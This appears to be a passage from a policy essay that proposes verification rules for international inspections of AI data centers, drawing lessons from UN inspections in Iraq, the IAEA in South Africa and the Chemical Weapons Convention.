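The clause that lets inspectors choose when to visit is the best one in the Procedures. Records reduce the need for surprise visits but do not remove it, because someone still has to check that the recording devices are connected to all the chips. An unannounced visit would also expose less than it did in Iraq if the inspectors went only to the devices and a random sample of racks.

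The valuable things in a data center leave by cable, so an agreement should map the site's boundary and identify every link that crosses it. It should also require notice before the owner adds chips or links. Duelfer gave up his request for notice of changes to the compounds, but the same concession would be serious at a data center, where a new building could double the number of chips.

Observers could still be useful if they understood the equipment. An engineer chosen by the host and another chosen by the inspectorate could watch what the inspectors connected to the machines and what they took away. Both would report afterwards. If either engineer arrived late, the inspection would go ahead without that person.

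The list of protected information should name model weights, training code and methods, customers' data, the content of classified workloads, and the site's defences. South Africa's two exclusions are a better guide than the undefined "legitimate concerns" in the 1998 memorandum. For everything on the list, the owner would have to offer inspectors another way to answer their question. A cheat could use the list to decide where to hide things, so the list should cover types of information and never whole rooms or buildings.

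Rules for data need to cover how the inspectorate itself collects and keeps it. UNMOVIC admitted that some of the documents UN inspectors collected were lost, misplaced or stolen, and that the inspectors had gathered much information they never used. The IAEA lost its files on the daily work in South Africa and shredded some of them after they turned up in 2008. Collecting less would reduce both the risk and the burden. UNMOVIC's rules for samples suggest a way to handle what inspectors do take. UNMOVIC split samples where possible, gave Iraq one portion and kept another for reference. With digital records, each side could keep a sealed copy, so that neither could alter the evidence later.

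The host should also be able to ask for secrets to be removed from the draft report, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1998 Iraq set out its objections to Duelfer's account in a letter that the UN circulated as *Letter dated 27 April 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998). The Council had received the account nine days before the date of the letter, so any real secret in it would already have been disclosed.

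With a named panel to hear appeals, the host could not do what Iraq did when it took the quarrel over helicopter photography to Annan. The chief inspector would decide first. The host could then appeal to three technical experts, chosen in advance and on call, who would have to answer within a few hours. Recording would continue in the meantime. If the host defied the panel, the inspectors would report a refusal and count the disputed chip time against the limit.

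Both sides would gain if the treaty stated how long inspections would last. UNSCOM's founders expected it to finish in about a year, but it lasted more than eight, which fed Iraq's suspicion that the inspections would never end. A five-year term, for example, would give the host an end date and inspectors an undisputed right to return until then. The technical rules would need revision more often, perhaps every year, because AI changes quickly. A host might still try to wait out the five years and begin its banned run the day after. The treaty could make renewal automatic unless a party gave a year's notice, which would give the other governments time to respond.
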